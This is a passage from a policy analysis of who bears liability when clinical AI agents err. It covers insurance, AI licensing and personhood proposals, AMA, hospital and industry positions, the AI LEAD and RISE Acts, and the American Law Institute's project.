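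Insurers can improve safety as well as pay claims. In the 1980s American anaesthetists studied insurers' closed claims and found that many deaths and brain injuries followed breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. This monitoring became standard, and injuries and premiums fell. Insurers could similarly refuse to cover a renewal agent that had no hard stop.

Insurers have few claims to learn from yet, and if none of them will sell a policy, a legal duty to buy one amounts to a ban. Doctronic's policy shows that at least one company could find cover. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* suggests that professional societies could set up shared risk pools with insurers, which would help other companies get cover. The required amount of cover should also rise with the number of patients an agent treats.

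### Licensing an AI as a practitioner

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA approves, clears or otherwise authorises it as a device. The bill is about three pages of definitions and does not specify who would pay for harm caused by a bad prescription.

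Some scholars would go further and make an AI a legal person that patients could sue. Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, pointed out in *Robot, Inc.* (2019) that software has no money, so it would only pass on payments from its makers and users. Legal personhood could even hurt patients, because they could recover no more than the amount set aside, much as creditors of a limited company can lose money when it fails.

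However, licensing does not require legal personhood. A state could license the company to run an agent for specified drugs, require tests and insurance, and suspend the licence after a pattern of errors. Utah's agreement with Doctronic already has several of these features.

The AMA rejects a physician's licence for AI. In November its press release *AMA: Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguished AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. Its October framework for agents is more flexible. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, describes four questions meant to guide decisions on liability and licensure. The two positions are compatible if an agent can earn permission for a particular task without becoming a doctor. But an agent that decides whether a months-old blood test is good enough is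 doing part of a doctor's job, and calling it a tool leaves unclear whom the patient can sue.

### What each group wants in late 2026

In *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, Muoio (2026) notes that the AMA's liability framework of 29 October, which splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, builds on its earlier guidance on governing clinical AI. In response to the White House's AI Action Plan, the AMA had also asked for "appropriately apportioned" liability and for limits on what physicians owe for AI errors.

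The November policy would change the law more. Bettelheim reports that besides the shield for physicians and compulsory insurance, the AMA wants laws that make AI companies disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Its best argument for the shield is that doctors can't always control what an AI system does. A system that ranks patients by urgency, for example, can misjudge one of them without the attending doctor ever knowing.

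The shield is close to what the AMA opposed in 1993. An organisation, not the doctor, would pay for injuries from mandatory AI tools. The difference is that doctors would keep their independence and liability in everything else. That may be a sensible compromise, but the argument from control is weak when a physician chose the agent for their own practice.

Hospitals want to leave monitoring to developers and vendors because, they argue, a buyer may be unable to see the flaws in a "black box." That is true of the model, but a hospital can find flaws in its own laboratory connections.

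AdvaMed wants the FDA to limit monitoring and keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices. The FDA is considering whether it needs a new framework, but it regulates only software that meets the legal definition of a device. A lighter monitoring duty would lower costs for device makers and leave injured patients with fewer records of earlier failures.

Patients' lawyers generally oppose immunity for anyone, including AI companies. Their trade group, the American Association for Justice, has fought malpractice caps for decades. Its members earn a share of what patients recover, so they too have a financial interest, but they are the only organised group in this dispute that regularly represents injured people. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and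 deploy AI are responsible for what it does, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". That trend has not yet produced a ruling on a clinical agent.

### Two federal bills that pull in opposite directions

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. A company that only uses a system would be liable in the developer's place mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use contract terms to waive users' rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

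Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. The bill would instead give developers immunity from civil suits over errors that occur when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model's training, uses and known weaknesses, along with the main instructions that govern its behaviour. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the immunity.

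| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on developers | Easier to sue | Immune for many professional uses, if they disclose enough |
| What the patient gains | A federal product claim | Public information about the model |
| What the patient loses | Little | The claim against the developer |
| Potassium case | The vendor cannot argue that its agent is a service | The vendor must show that a professional used the agent |

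Lummis's bill relies on an informed professional to protect the client, as the learned-intermediary doctrine does, so it has the same weakness when an agent acts alone. In the potassium case, no doctor used the agent to reach a decision, so the vendor would have trouble claiming immunity. If a doctor had approved sixty renewals with one click, the vendor would have a stronger claim to immunity, but the patient would have had hardly any more protection.

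The AI LEAD Act's main risk is that developers would keep useful clinical software off the market. Its supporters can reply that makers of drugs and pacemakers have worked under product liability for decades. The Act also does little about a hospital that sets up a sound agent badly, so patients would still need state malpractice law.

The RISE Act and the AMA's shield would combine badly. If Congress passed both, the developer would be immune because a physician had used the tool, and the physician would be protected for having used it as intended. Only the hospital would be left to pay, and there may be no hospital involved when the doctor is in private practice.

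Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin and Lummis are leaving the Senate that month. Hawley remains and could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act, but the RISE Act would need a new sponsor.

### The American Law Institute's project

Courts may not have to wait for Congress to reform liability. In October 2024, the American Law Institute announced a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. It will produce *Principles of the Law*, which the Institute writes when there is too little settled law to restate. Like a restatement, the principles will have no legal force until a court or legislature adopts them, and no final text appears to exist yet.

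Michelle Mello told Medical Brief that courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues around medical AI. The Institute's project could help them do so more consistently, particularly on questions that come up in every field, such as how to judge a model that changes after sale. Courts cannot create a compensation fund or require AI companies to buy insurance, but they could extend hospitals' existing duties case by case until those duties resembled enterprise liability. American hospitals lost their immunity as charities in roughly this way, over several decades.
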